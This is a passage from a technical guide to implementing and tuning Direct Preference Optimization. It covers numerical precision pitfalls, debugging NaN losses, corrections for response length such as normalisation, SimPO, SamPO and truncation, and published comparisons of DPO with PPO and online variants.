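2. Align the logits with the tokens. The logits at one position predict the next token, so the code drops the last position's logits and the first token. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* does this in a reinforcement-learning loss, after converting the logits to 32-bit.
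3. Apply log-softmax in 32-bit and select the log-probability of each token that appears in the response.
4. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, token by token.
5. Set the result to zero at prompt and padding positions. Assigning zero is safer than multiplying by a mask of zeros and ones, because zero times infinity is NaN.
6. Sum the differences in 32-bit, take the margin, multiply by beta and apply the stable log-sigmoid.

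Torchtune's code sums each model's token log-probabilities before subtracting one total from the other. In 32-bit floating point, this order makes little difference, since representable values near 1,500 are only 0.0001 apart. Subtracting token by token before summing reduces the rounding error if the values are later converted to bfloat16. If the token differences average 0.02 nats, their sum over 2,000 tokens is 40, which bfloat16 rounds by at most 0.125 nats, compared with up to 4 nats for totals near 1,500.

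Subtracting token by token requires more storage if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance. For 60,000 pairs with 2,000 tokens in each response, storing a 32-bit value for every token takes about 1 gigabyte, compared with half a megabyte for one sum per response.

Computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance also makes it easier to introduce a mismatch. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation for open-instruct, describes this caching. If the developer changes the precision or truncation length after building the cache, the two models' values are no longer comparable. TRL also allows a larger batch size for the caching pass, which can change the padding and the kernels. Kernel differences are probably a smaller concern than precision differences, since Dirhoussi and colleagues found the remaining gap negligible when both sides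 used bfloat16.

### Checks at the first step

At the first step, the margin should be zero and the loss 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. TRL disables dropout in both models by default but doesn't log the first step separately, so the developer needs to turn on first-step logging to check these values.

Reward accuracy is a more sensitive test. Hugging Face defines it as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. If every reward is exactly zero, no pair meets that condition and the accuracy is 0. An accuracy near 0.5 at the first step means small random differences are breaking the ties, for example because the two models use different kernels.

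Random differences also raise the loss. For $z$ near zero, $-\log\sigma(z)$ is approximately $0.693-z/2+z^2/8$. If $\beta\Delta$ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, the average loss is about 0.713 instead of 0.693. Dropout and mismatched precision can both produce this pattern.

Passing these checks does not rule out errors that affect both models equally. If the code stores both sums in bfloat16, misaligns the tokens by one position or counts padding as text, identical models still give identical results and the margin is still zero. Two further tests can catch these errors:

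- **Extra padding.** Compute the log-probability of a short response on its own, then again in a batch with a much longer one. The two values should agree to within rounding error.
- **Higher precision.** After a few dozen training steps, recompute the log-ratios of some long responses with both models and the sums entirely in 32-bit. Individual differences of several nats, or log-ratios that are all multiples of 8, point to rounding.

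### Diagnosing a failed run

The arithmetic behind these failures is certain, but there is little evidence of how often they damage DPO runs, and most of it comes from code comments and individual users' reports. For example, a June 2024 report in Hugging Face's issue tracker describes NaN losses during DPO evaluation. Such reports show that undefined losses occur, but not how often, or how much undetected rounding affects the trained model.

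In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, the user jdebaer did trace the cause to a setting in TRL 0.16.0 that kept only the last 1,024 positions of each padded sequence. When a batch mixed short and long responses, this could remove all of a short response and leave only padding. The average logit was then NaN because the code averaged an empty set, while the summed log-probability was zero.

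The loss can stay finite in this case. If the reference model's sum is also zero, the missing response has a log-ratio of zero, and the model trains only on the other response in the pair. If the reference value comes from a cache built without the truncation, the log-ratio is wrong. For example, a missing 50-token response that the reference model scored at −1 nat per token would get a log-ratio of 50 nats. Hugging Face has since deprecated the setting.

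TRL's current default keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the combined prompt and response. With a 300-token prompt, a 4,000-token response is cut to its first 724 tokens. If two responses differ only after that point, the pair has a loss of 0.693 and no gradient. Truncation also hides the length effects that the developer may be trying to study, because it cuts all long responses to the same prompt to the same length. TRL doesn't log an error when this happens, so the developer has to count how many sequences reach the limit.

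The effects of too high a learning rate usually emerge over many steps, whereas a numerical fault can appear in a single batch. TRL's default learning rate for DPO is $10^{-6}$, but the general trainer it builds on uses $5\times10^{-5}$, so a developer who writes a custom DPO loop around the general trainer could start with a rate 50 times as high. The next table compares the usual signs of the two problems.

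| Cause | Loss | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Float16 overflow inside the model | Undefined on particular batches | Infinite or undefined logits, which become finite in bfloat16 or 32-bit |
| Sigmoid followed by logarithm | Infinite or undefined | Finite log-probabilities and a very negative margin |
| Response with no unmasked tokens | Often finite | Undefined average logits and a summed log-probability of exactly zero |
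| Padding counted as text | 0.693 at first, erratic later | Log-probabilities that change with the amount of padding |
| Truncation | Finite | Many sequences exactly at the length limit |
| Learning rate too high | Falls, then jumps above 0.693 | Rising gradient norm and sharply falling log-probabilities, also in 32-bit |
| Weights stored in bfloat16 | Stays near 0.693 | Normal gradient norm but almost no change in the rewards |

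By default, TRL leaves NaN and infinite losses out of the average it logs, so the logged loss can hide undefined values. If the loss was undefined at every step since the last log entry, the log can show zero, which looks like perfect training. A genuine loss near zero comes with large positive reward margins. The developer should turn off the filter (`logging_nan_inf_filter`) and watch the gradient norm, which TRL records before clipping.

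If any gradient is undefined (NaN), gradient clipping makes every gradient in the batch NaN, because it scales them all by a norm that is also NaN. AdamW then stores NaN in its running averages and passes it to the weights. A float16 gradient scaler normally skips such a step, but bfloat16 runs often don't use a scaler. Once the weights contain NaN, the developer has to restore both the weights and the optimiser's state from an earlier checkpoint.

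From that checkpoint, the developer can run the failing batch one pair at a time and check the logits, token log-probabilities, sums, margin, loss and gradient in that order. The fault begins at the first undefined value. If the fault disappears when the whole calculation runs in 32-bit precision, the number format is the likely cause. If it remains, the developer should look for empty responses and mask errors before lowering the learning rate.

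## Correcting the loss for long responses

Length affects DPO's margin even when the arithmetic is careful, so researchers have changed the loss. Some of their corrections make the margin independent of length, while others have the different goal of pushing the policy toward shorter answers.

An example pair, with one response of 300 tokens and another of 3,000, makes the corrections easier to compare. Training has so far raised the average log-probability per token by 0.03 nats in the preferred response and 0.02 nats in the rejected one, so the policy has begun to favour the right response. If people preferred the short response, ordinary DPO computes a margin of 9 − 60 = −51 nats, and at a beta of 0.1 the pair has a weight of 0.994. If they preferred the long one, the margin is 90 − 6 = 84 nats and the weight is 0.0002.

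### Dividing by length

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by its response's number of tokens. The loss is still $-\log\sigma(z)$, but with

$$z=\beta_n\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}d_t^{\,w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}d_t^{\,l}\right]$$

As before, $d_t$ is a token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The brackets now contain the difference between the two average token shifts, which is 0.01 nats for the example pair. With a normalised beta of 5, $z$ is 0.05 and the weight is 0.49, whichever response people preferred.

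Beta has to change when the loss is normalised by length. Each token's shift then has the coefficient $\beta_n/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, so the same normalised beta acts like a smaller summed beta as responses get longer.

| Response length in tokens | Summed beta equivalent to a normalised beta of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.0017 |
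| 5,000 | 0.001 |

If a developer switches to the normalised loss but leaves beta at 0.1, the effect on 500-token responses is equivalent to a beta of 0.0002 in the summed loss. Every pair then keeps a weight near one half for the whole run. It is reasonable to start with the old beta multiplied by the typical response length, then run a new sweep.

Normalising by length also changes which pairs dominate a batch. It replaces the total number of tokens, $T_w+T_l$, with 2 in the worst-case bound on the gradient, so a pair of 3,300 tokens has the same bound as a pair of 600. Within the example pair, however, each token of the short response now has ten times the coefficient of each token of the long one.

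### What normalising gives up

The two responses in a pair no longer share a coefficient. As with AdaDPO's unequal coefficients, the term with $\log Z(x)$ therefore fails to cancel, and DPO's derivation breaks down. Solving the normalised loss for its own optimum shows what takes its place. If the implicit rewards match the true rewards up to a shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta_n}\right)$$

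where $T$ is the length of $y$ and $c(x)$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum of the sequence-level objective multiplies two equally good responses by the same factor. Here the factor depends on length. If both responses in the example had a reward 0.05 above $c(x)$, the 300-token response would gain 3 nats and the 3,000-token response 30 nats, which multiplies their probabilities by about 20 and $10^{13}$. Two equally bad responses would lose probability in the same lopsided way.

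This optimum therefore does not solve the objective with a KL penalty on whole responses. Beta no longer sets the penalty per nat of drift, and instead controls something closer to drift per token. That control is also weak at common settings. If 88% of people prefer one response, the optimum requires the average shift per token to differ by 0.4 nats between the two responses at a normalised beta of 5. If the preferred response supplied all of that difference, it would gain 120 nats at 300 tokens or 1,200 nats at 3,000. Under ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1, it would gain 20 nats at any length.

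Actual runs stop far short of such values, so the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on drift. This makes measuring the KL on fresh samples more important when using the normalised loss.

### SimPO and the missing reference

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give SimPO's implicit reward as beta times the average log-probability of a response's tokens, with no reference model. The full SimPO loss also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$, by which the preferred response should win:

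$$z=\beta_s\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]-\gamma$$

Dropping the reference model saves either the memory needed to hold it or the pass that caches its log-probabilities, but it reintroduces a length effect that DPO avoids. Later tokens in a response are usually easier to predict than early ones, as Xiao and colleagues confirmed by measurement, so long responses tend to have higher average log-probabilities per token. Suppose that, before training, this average is −0.6 nats for the 300-token response and −0.4 for the 3,000-token response. With $\beta_s$ at 5 and $\gamma$ at zero, the pair starts with a weight of 0.73 if people preferred the short response and 0.27 if they preferred the long one. In DPO, with or without normalisation, the weight starts at 0.5 in both cases.

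SimPO doesn't reliably shorten a model's answers either. Xiao and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train two models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters for both models, compared with 1,569 and 1,644 for DPO's. SimPO's length-corrected win rate was higher than DPO's, at 20.0% against 12.9% for the Mistral model and 28.0% against 16.9% for the Llama model. Those results are a reason to try SimPO for quality, but switching to it removes the only term in the loss that refers to the starting model, which is a drawback for a developer worried about drift.

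### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, change the objective and leave the log-ratios alone. They subtract a penalty of $a$ for every token from the reward, which makes the optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-aT)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ as in the original derivation gives

$$z=\beta\Delta+a\,(T_w-T_l)$$

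The length term acts as a penalty even though a longer preferred response raises $z$, because a higher $z$ lowers the pair's weight and so weakens its push toward long answers. Both responses share the same beta, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels, and minimising the loss still optimises a KL-penalised objective that includes the length penalty.

This penalty does not make the margin independent of length. With $m_w$ and $m_l$ again for the average token shifts, and bars for means over the two responses,

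$$z=\beta\,\bar T\,(m_w-m_l)+(\beta\,\bar m+a)(T_w-T_l)$$

The second term is zero only when the average shift is $-a/\beta$. With a penalty of 0.001 per token and a beta of 0.1, the policy would have to lower log-probabilities by an average of 0.01 nats per token. In the example, training has raised them instead, so the penalty widens the gap between the weights in the two cases. The weight becomes 0.9996 if people preferred the short response and 0.00002 if they preferred the long one.

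The size of $a$ has to suit the length differences in the data. A penalty of 0.01 per token amounts to a moderate one unit of reward when two chat answers differ by 100 tokens. The example pair differs by 2,700 tokens, so $z$ would start at 27 or −27. If people preferred the long response, the pair would have almost no influence on training from the first step.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-examined Park and colleagues' results. The penalty shortened answers, but in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on responses sampled from the trained policies (correlations of about 0.44 to 0.61). For ordinary DPO, the correlation was weak on preference data like the training set but substantial on the policy's own samples, so checking only the preference data would have missed the stronger correlation.

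Part of this correlation would appear even without a bias toward long answers, because log-ratios tend to add up over text that a policy writes itself, as they did in the reasoning solutions that Yang and colleagues plotted. The implicit reward still depended on length after the penalty, but the correlation doesn't show how much of that dependence was a preference for length.

Penalising length can also make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward model's score, and ran four seeds at each of three strengths. From no penalty to the strongest, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so testing only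 that would have missed the decline on TriviaQA. The experiment used an explicit reward model and capped responses at 256 tokens, so it suggests a risk for DPO with a length penalty but does not show that the same decline occurs there.

### Balancing length in the data

A developer can also apply the penalty when choosing the pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DICE that does this. DICE starts with a DPO-trained model, samples several responses to each prompt and scores them with the model's own implicit reward. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a new pair for another round of DPO. Without the penalty, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

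DICE subtracts a penalty for each character before ranking the responses, and a random search finds the penalty that brings the mean length difference closest to zero. A penalty of 0.023 reduced the difference from 1,031 to −21. The search compares only lengths, so it needs no extra training runs, unlike tuning Park and colleagues' penalty. The complete method raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.02 points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.35 for one based on Llama 3. It also mixed in human preference data from the first round, so these gains are not due to the penalty alone.

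With balanced lengths, the dataset contains pairs that oppose a uniform shift in either direction, but individual pairs can still differ greatly in length when the mean difference is near zero. At roughly four characters per token, the responses in the example pair differ by 10,800 characters, so a penalty of 0.023 per character would lower the long response's reward by 248 units relative to the short one. Almost no difference in quality could make up for that, so a dataset that includes long reasoning needs its own search for a penalty value.

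Balancing response lengths can also remove information that people care about. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths in a reward model's training data lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

### Counting the same number of tokens in both responses

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, sums token shifts as DPO does, but uses the same number of tokens from each response. It sets $k=\min(T_w,T_l)$, draws $k$ token positions at random from each response, and adds up only the shifts at those positions. For the example pair, it uses all 300 tokens of the short response and a random 300 of the long one.

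On average, the result is $k(m_w-m_l)$, or 3 nats here. SamPO therefore behaves like length-normalised DPO with a beta of $\beta k$, which is 30 for this pair. Lu and colleagues also considered averaging the shifts and multiplying by the mean length of the two responses, which would give 16.5 nats. They chose sampling because averaging removes the variation among tokens.

If token shifts in the long response have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the sum of a random 300 varies by about 4.9 nats from draw to draw, more than the 3 nats being measured. At a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight typically falls between 0.31 and 0.55. The loss also omits nine-tenths of the long response's tokens in any single epoch. Lu and colleagues report that SamPO improved on DPO by 5% to 12% across three models of different sizes and prevented the collapse they saw when every preferred response was the shorter one.

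LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues' *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, counts tokens up to the shorter length in full and discounts the rest. A response's log-ratio becomes

$$\sum_{t\le k}d_t+\kappa\sum_{t>k}d_t,\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With $\kappa$ at 0.5 and the same average shift throughout each response, the long response in the example contributes 33 nats instead of 60 when people rejected it. The pair's weight falls only from 0.994 to 0.92, so extreme length differences need a much smaller $\kappa$. Liu, Bai and colleagues report answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's. Their argument about exploding gradients was mistaken, but the discount does not depend on that argument.

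### Truncating both responses

Setting $\kappa$ to zero cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. Xiao and colleagues independently developed the same method, which they call POET, for a different reason. They argue that the opening of a response largely determines its quality, while DPO's sum gives the opening no more weight than any other part.

To test this, they cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had models complete the openings, and scored the results with a reward model. Even short openings from preferred responses led to higher scores than those from rejected ones. The gap grew with longer openings, but by less and less.

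Xiao and colleagues also prove that training on openings of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as training on whole responses. The proof requires labels that compare how well each opening is expected to turn out, but the datasets have labels only for complete responses. The researchers therefore checked how often these labels would still be correct after truncation. They were correct for 98.5% and 93.8% of pairs in two datasets of responses generated by the model being trained, and for 91.4% in UltraFeedback, where other models generated the responses.

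The next table compares DPO with and without truncation on AlpacaEval 2. Win rates are in percent and lengths in characters.

| Starting model | Length-corrected, DPO | Length-corrected, truncated | Raw, DPO | Raw, truncated | Length, DPO | Length, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 12.9 | 24.7 | 10.6 | 17.7 | 1,569 | 1,401 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 16.9 | 28.4 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 1,644 | 1,403 |
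| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 1,998 | 1,615 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.4 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 2,026 | 1,756 |

The two models with only supervised fine-tuning improved on every measure. For the two instruct models, the raw win rate fell, and on Arena-Hard the Llama model dropped from 36.3% to 29.1%. Their apparent gains in length-corrected win rate may come from flaws in the correction. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed. The instruct models' gains of 1.3 and 4.5 points are smaller than that 6-point difference, while the other two models' gains of more than 11 points are well above it.

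With SimPO, by contrast, truncation made answers longer, at 1,939 and 1,964 characters for the first two models. Truncation evidently does more than remove a bias toward length.

### The corrections side by side

The table shows the example pair's weight under each correction that uses the reference model. The weights are based on a beta of 0.1 (except for the normalised loss), the average draw for SamPO, and an average shift that stays the same throughout each response.

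| Loss | Setting | Weight, short response preferred | Weight, long response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.994 | 0.0002 |
| Length-normalised DPO | beta = 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Length penalty | 0.001 per token | 0.9996 | 0.00002 |
| SamPO | none | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| LD-DPO | discount = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.013 |
| Truncation | none | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Normalising, sampling and truncating all remove the effect of which response is longer, but truncating needs less compute. Normalising and sampling still run the models over all 3,300 tokens, while truncating runs them over 600, about 82% fewer. However, truncating discards most of the long response, including the token that ends it.

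### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes the log-probability sums in ordinary DPO very large. *Limite 1B*, the October 2026 report on a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, describes training on such text using length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5. Ai2 had earlier used the same loss and beta for Tülu 3.

Limite's developers ran DPO for one epoch after distilling solutions from a larger model and before any reinforcement learning. They made 140 updates of 128 pairs each, 17,920 pairs in total, with a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. Every pair fitted within a 65,536-token context, so none was truncated. The pairs came from the mathematics part of a dataset that Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. In each pair, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred solution and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Nobody has to label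 such pairs, but any systematic difference between the two models, including in length, becomes part of the preference.

After DPO, Limite's answers became 19% to 59% longer on all seven benchmarks. The table shows three of these benchmarks, with the change in accuracy in percentage points at two context limits.

| Benchmark | Mean tokens before DPO | Mean tokens after DPO | Accuracy change at 64k | Accuracy change at 128k |
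|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 24,219 | 32,800 | +1.9 | +9.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 39,323 | 49,517 | −4.9 | +6.6 |
| ArXivMath, May 2026 | 40,908 | 65,128 | −4.7 | +4.2 |

With the larger context, accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks. With the smaller one, it fell on four, most likely because more solutions reached the 61,440-token limit before giving an answer. Evaluating the checkpoint at only one of these limits would have been misleading.

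The report argues that averaging keeps the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer responses. That is true of the margin, but the model's responses still grew longer. The developers report no run with ordinary DPO, so their results can't show how averaging affected this growth, if at all. The first round of reinforcement learning, which capped responses at 61,440 tokens, shortened the average response on AIME 2026 to 19,502 tokens, while accuracy at the smaller context limit rose by a further 4 points.

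At 24,000 tokens, a normalised beta of 5 is equivalent to a summed beta of about 0.0002, so it constrained the policy very little. The short run and the decaying learning rate probably did more to keep the policy near its starting point.

### Long prompts

In ordinary DPO, a long prompt cancels out of the margin, but the length-normalised loss must divide by the number of response tokens only. If the code also counted a 100,000-token prompt, the short response's reward would be more than 300 times too small and the long response's about 34 times too small.

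Memory is a greater obstacle. With Limite's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the 32-bit logits for a single response of 65,536 tokens would take about 40 gigabytes. Training code can avoid this by computing the log-probabilities for a few thousand positions at a time. When a short answer follows a long document, the code needs logits only for the answer, although the model still has to process the document. Truncating the combined prompt and response is especially risky in this case because it can remove the whole answer.

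### Preferences over single steps

Long solutions often share a correct beginning and diverge at one mistake. A label for the whole solution does not identify that mistake, and every token after it counts as much as the mistake itself. *Limite 1B* raises the same concern about reinforcement learning, where an otherwise sound derivation may fail because of only a few decisions. Its last run therefore included training a value model, so that different tokens could receive different credit.

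With DPO, a developer can instead compare two possible next steps after the same beginning. If $p$ is the shared part of the solution, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the better and worse next steps, the margin becomes

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,p)}$$

If the two steps have 60 tokens each, the loss covers 120 tokens however long the solution is. An ordinary beta for summed log-probabilities then works as it does for short answers, without length normalisation. DPO's derivation still holds, with the prompt and the shared beginning together as the context.

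The labels are hard to obtain. One option, adapted from how Xiao and colleagues measured openings, is to complete the solution several times from each candidate step and compare how often the final answer is correct. Suppose the 3,000-token solution goes wrong after 1,200 tokens. Eight completions of 1,800 tokens from each of two steps would require generating 28,800 tokens for one pair. The comparison would still be noisy, because with eight samples a success rate near one half has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The best candidates are pairs of steps that differ clearly, such as when one step makes an arithmetic error.

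### Which correction suits which data

For short chat answers of similar length, standard DPO is a reasonable first choice. The developer can group held-out pairs by whether the preferred or rejected response is longer and compare the groups' average weights as training proceeds. If the averages stay close, the loss needs little correction.

Length-normalised DPO is the better default when a dataset mixes short answers with long reasoning, or when lengths within pairs differ widely. It needs a new beta and closer monitoring of the KL, but it uses every token and adds no sampling noise. SamPO is worth testing mainly when a developer wants to keep the scale of DPO's summed log-ratios. SimPO suits projects that cannot run a reference model and can check drift by other means.

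If people prefer longer answers more often than the content justifies, changing how the loss counts tokens won't correct the labels. Balancing the pairs by length or adding a length penalty addresses this bias more directly. Both are poor choices for mathematics or detailed explanations, where an answer may need the extra tokens to be correct.

Truncation suits chat data where the difference in quality appears early, and LD-DPO is a milder option when the later text still matters. Neither suits solutions whose correctness depends on the last line. Cutting the 3,000-token solution at 300 tokens would probably leave only its opening remarks, and the label would then depend on text that the loss excludes. For such solutions, the developer should train on the whole trace with a normalised loss, or on single steps if the errors are easy to locate.

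Any correction should be judged by the responses the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as average length, since pressure against length can affect either. Across 14,375 responses in their data to people who had behaved badly, those that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so favoring shorter responses could also favor sycophantic ones.

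## Deciding between DPO and PPO

Results differ on whether DPO or PPO trains the better model. Some of the difference comes from how well researchers tuned PPO, and a larger part seems to come from whether the policy trains on responses it recently generated. Neither the fixed beta nor response length explains much of the difference.

### The film-review experiment

DPO's clearest win over PPO is in a film-review test by Rafailov and colleagues, where it achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on reviews, then trained it to continue the openings of reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also supplied the true reward. The experiment had 22 runs, divided among DPO, PPO and some simpler methods, with reward and KL measured every 100 steps.

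KL control can't explain why DPO beat PPO here, because only the PPO runs had a KL target, while each DPO run had a fixed beta. Errors in a learned reward model don't explain it either, since DPO also beat PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's score.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute PPO's instability to noise in its gradient. Suppose two responses to a prompt have rewards of 10 and 11. If PPO used these rewards directly, it would strongly push up the probability of both responses, and push only slightly harder on the better one. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 leaves −0.5 and 0.5, which is a much cleaner signal. PPO has to learn the baseline with its value model, and if that model is poor, the noise remains. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so it needs no baseline.

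The texts were short for both methods, so length was unlikely to affect the results much. The experiment is weak evidence about large models or long responses.

The same paper compared DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared these policies at chosen sampling temperatures, not at a common KL, so the results don't show which method performs better for the same drift from the reference model.

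### PPO's wins in 2024

Xu and colleagues showed how much a comparison between DPO and PPO can depend on PPO's settings. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five generated programs passed its tests. The fine-tuned starting model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (how much better each outcome was than the value model predicted) brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

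With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on most measures. The dialogue results in the next table are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming results are for Code Llama 34B. Iterated DPO generates new responses with the latest policy and labels them for another round of training.

| Method | HH-RLHF, reward | SafeRLHF, safe responses | APPS, introductory | CodeContests, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 52.1% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
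| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

PPO did better with a reference model that follows the policy, which weakens the pull toward the starting model, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from tighter control of drift. The token sum in DPO's loss can't explain the whole gap either, because iterated DPO kept that loss and still closed about 63% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF.

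DPO's safety depended heavily on the responses used to fine-tune the starting model. When Xu and colleagues started DPO from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses on SafeRLHF were safe. This rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Iterated DPO, which uses fresh responses, matched PPO's safety but remained much less helpful.

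The programming results are harder to explain. Tests gave both methods nearly perfect feedback on APPS, yet iterated DPO made the model worse. When none of the model's five programs was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The model might never have written such a program, so these pairs may have brought back the mismatch that iteration was supposed to remove. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO used the dataset's correct and incorrect programs throughout, and the model wrote meaningless fragments after training. It is unclear from the scores whether program length contributed to these failures.

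*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller gap. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with both methods on the same five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each, and tested the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was higher with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 overall. PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, as DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

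The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. PPO samples new responses during training, so it could reinforce step-by-step work that earned more reward, whereas DPO could learn only from the responses in its dataset. Some of the gain in reasoning might therefore come from exploration rather than from how DPO adds up log-ratios.

All of these experiments changed both the loss and the source of the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) used the same loss in both arms, IPO, which is the squared-error variant of DPO. The offline arm trained on responses from a fixed dataset. The online arm trained on responses from the current policy, ranked by a preference model fitted to that same dataset. A separate "golden" preference model judged the results.

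At the same KL from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons on all four tasks (summarising, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat). Their best scores were also higher, most clearly for summarising and helpfulness. The online runs used one fixed set of settings, while the offline results pooled runs from a sweep over many, so any advantage from tuning would have gone to the offline policies.

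Both arms used the same length normalisation and KL control, which leaves sampling as the cause of the gap. Poorer preference classification doesn't explain it, because the offline policies were better at telling which response in a pair was preferred but wrote worse responses. Broader coverage in the offline dataset didn't convincingly explain the gap either, although generating the dataset with a policy close to the starting model helped. The study is weaker evidence about PPO itself, because neither arm had a value model or a clipped update.

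### Fresh samples with DPO's loss

DPO can also train on responses from the current policy. Roitman describes online DPO as a loop in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The best and worst responses form a pair for the usual DPO loss, and the updated policy writes the next set. Online DPO needs a reward model or a program that checks answers, but unlike PPO, it doesn't need a value model.

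Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared several versions of this loop with GRPO, the PPO relative that has no value model. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the program that generates responses received the policy's latest weights. In the offline version, it never received them, so the starting model wrote all the responses. In the fully online version, it received them after every update.

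On mathematics, where a program checked the answers, the starting model solved 47.4% of Math500. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and DPO with new weights every 100 updates reached 58.9%. Fully online DPO and GRPO scored 58.7% and 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The next table gives the results for general instructions, where a reward model scored the training responses and GPT-4 judged the final ones.

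| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Here, training with DPO's loss gives most of the advantage that one might credit to reinforcement learning. The offline arm is especially informative because its responses came from the starting model, so they matched the policy at the beginning of training and became outdated as it changed. Even so, generating new responses only once every 10 to 100 updates was enough.

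The ranking of online DPO and GRPO depended on the judge. With GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4. Lanchantin and colleagues also updated DPO's reference model along with the generator in some configurations, so their results don't isolate the effect of a fixed reference or compare the methods at equal KL. GRPO also lacks PPO's value model, which matters for long sequences.

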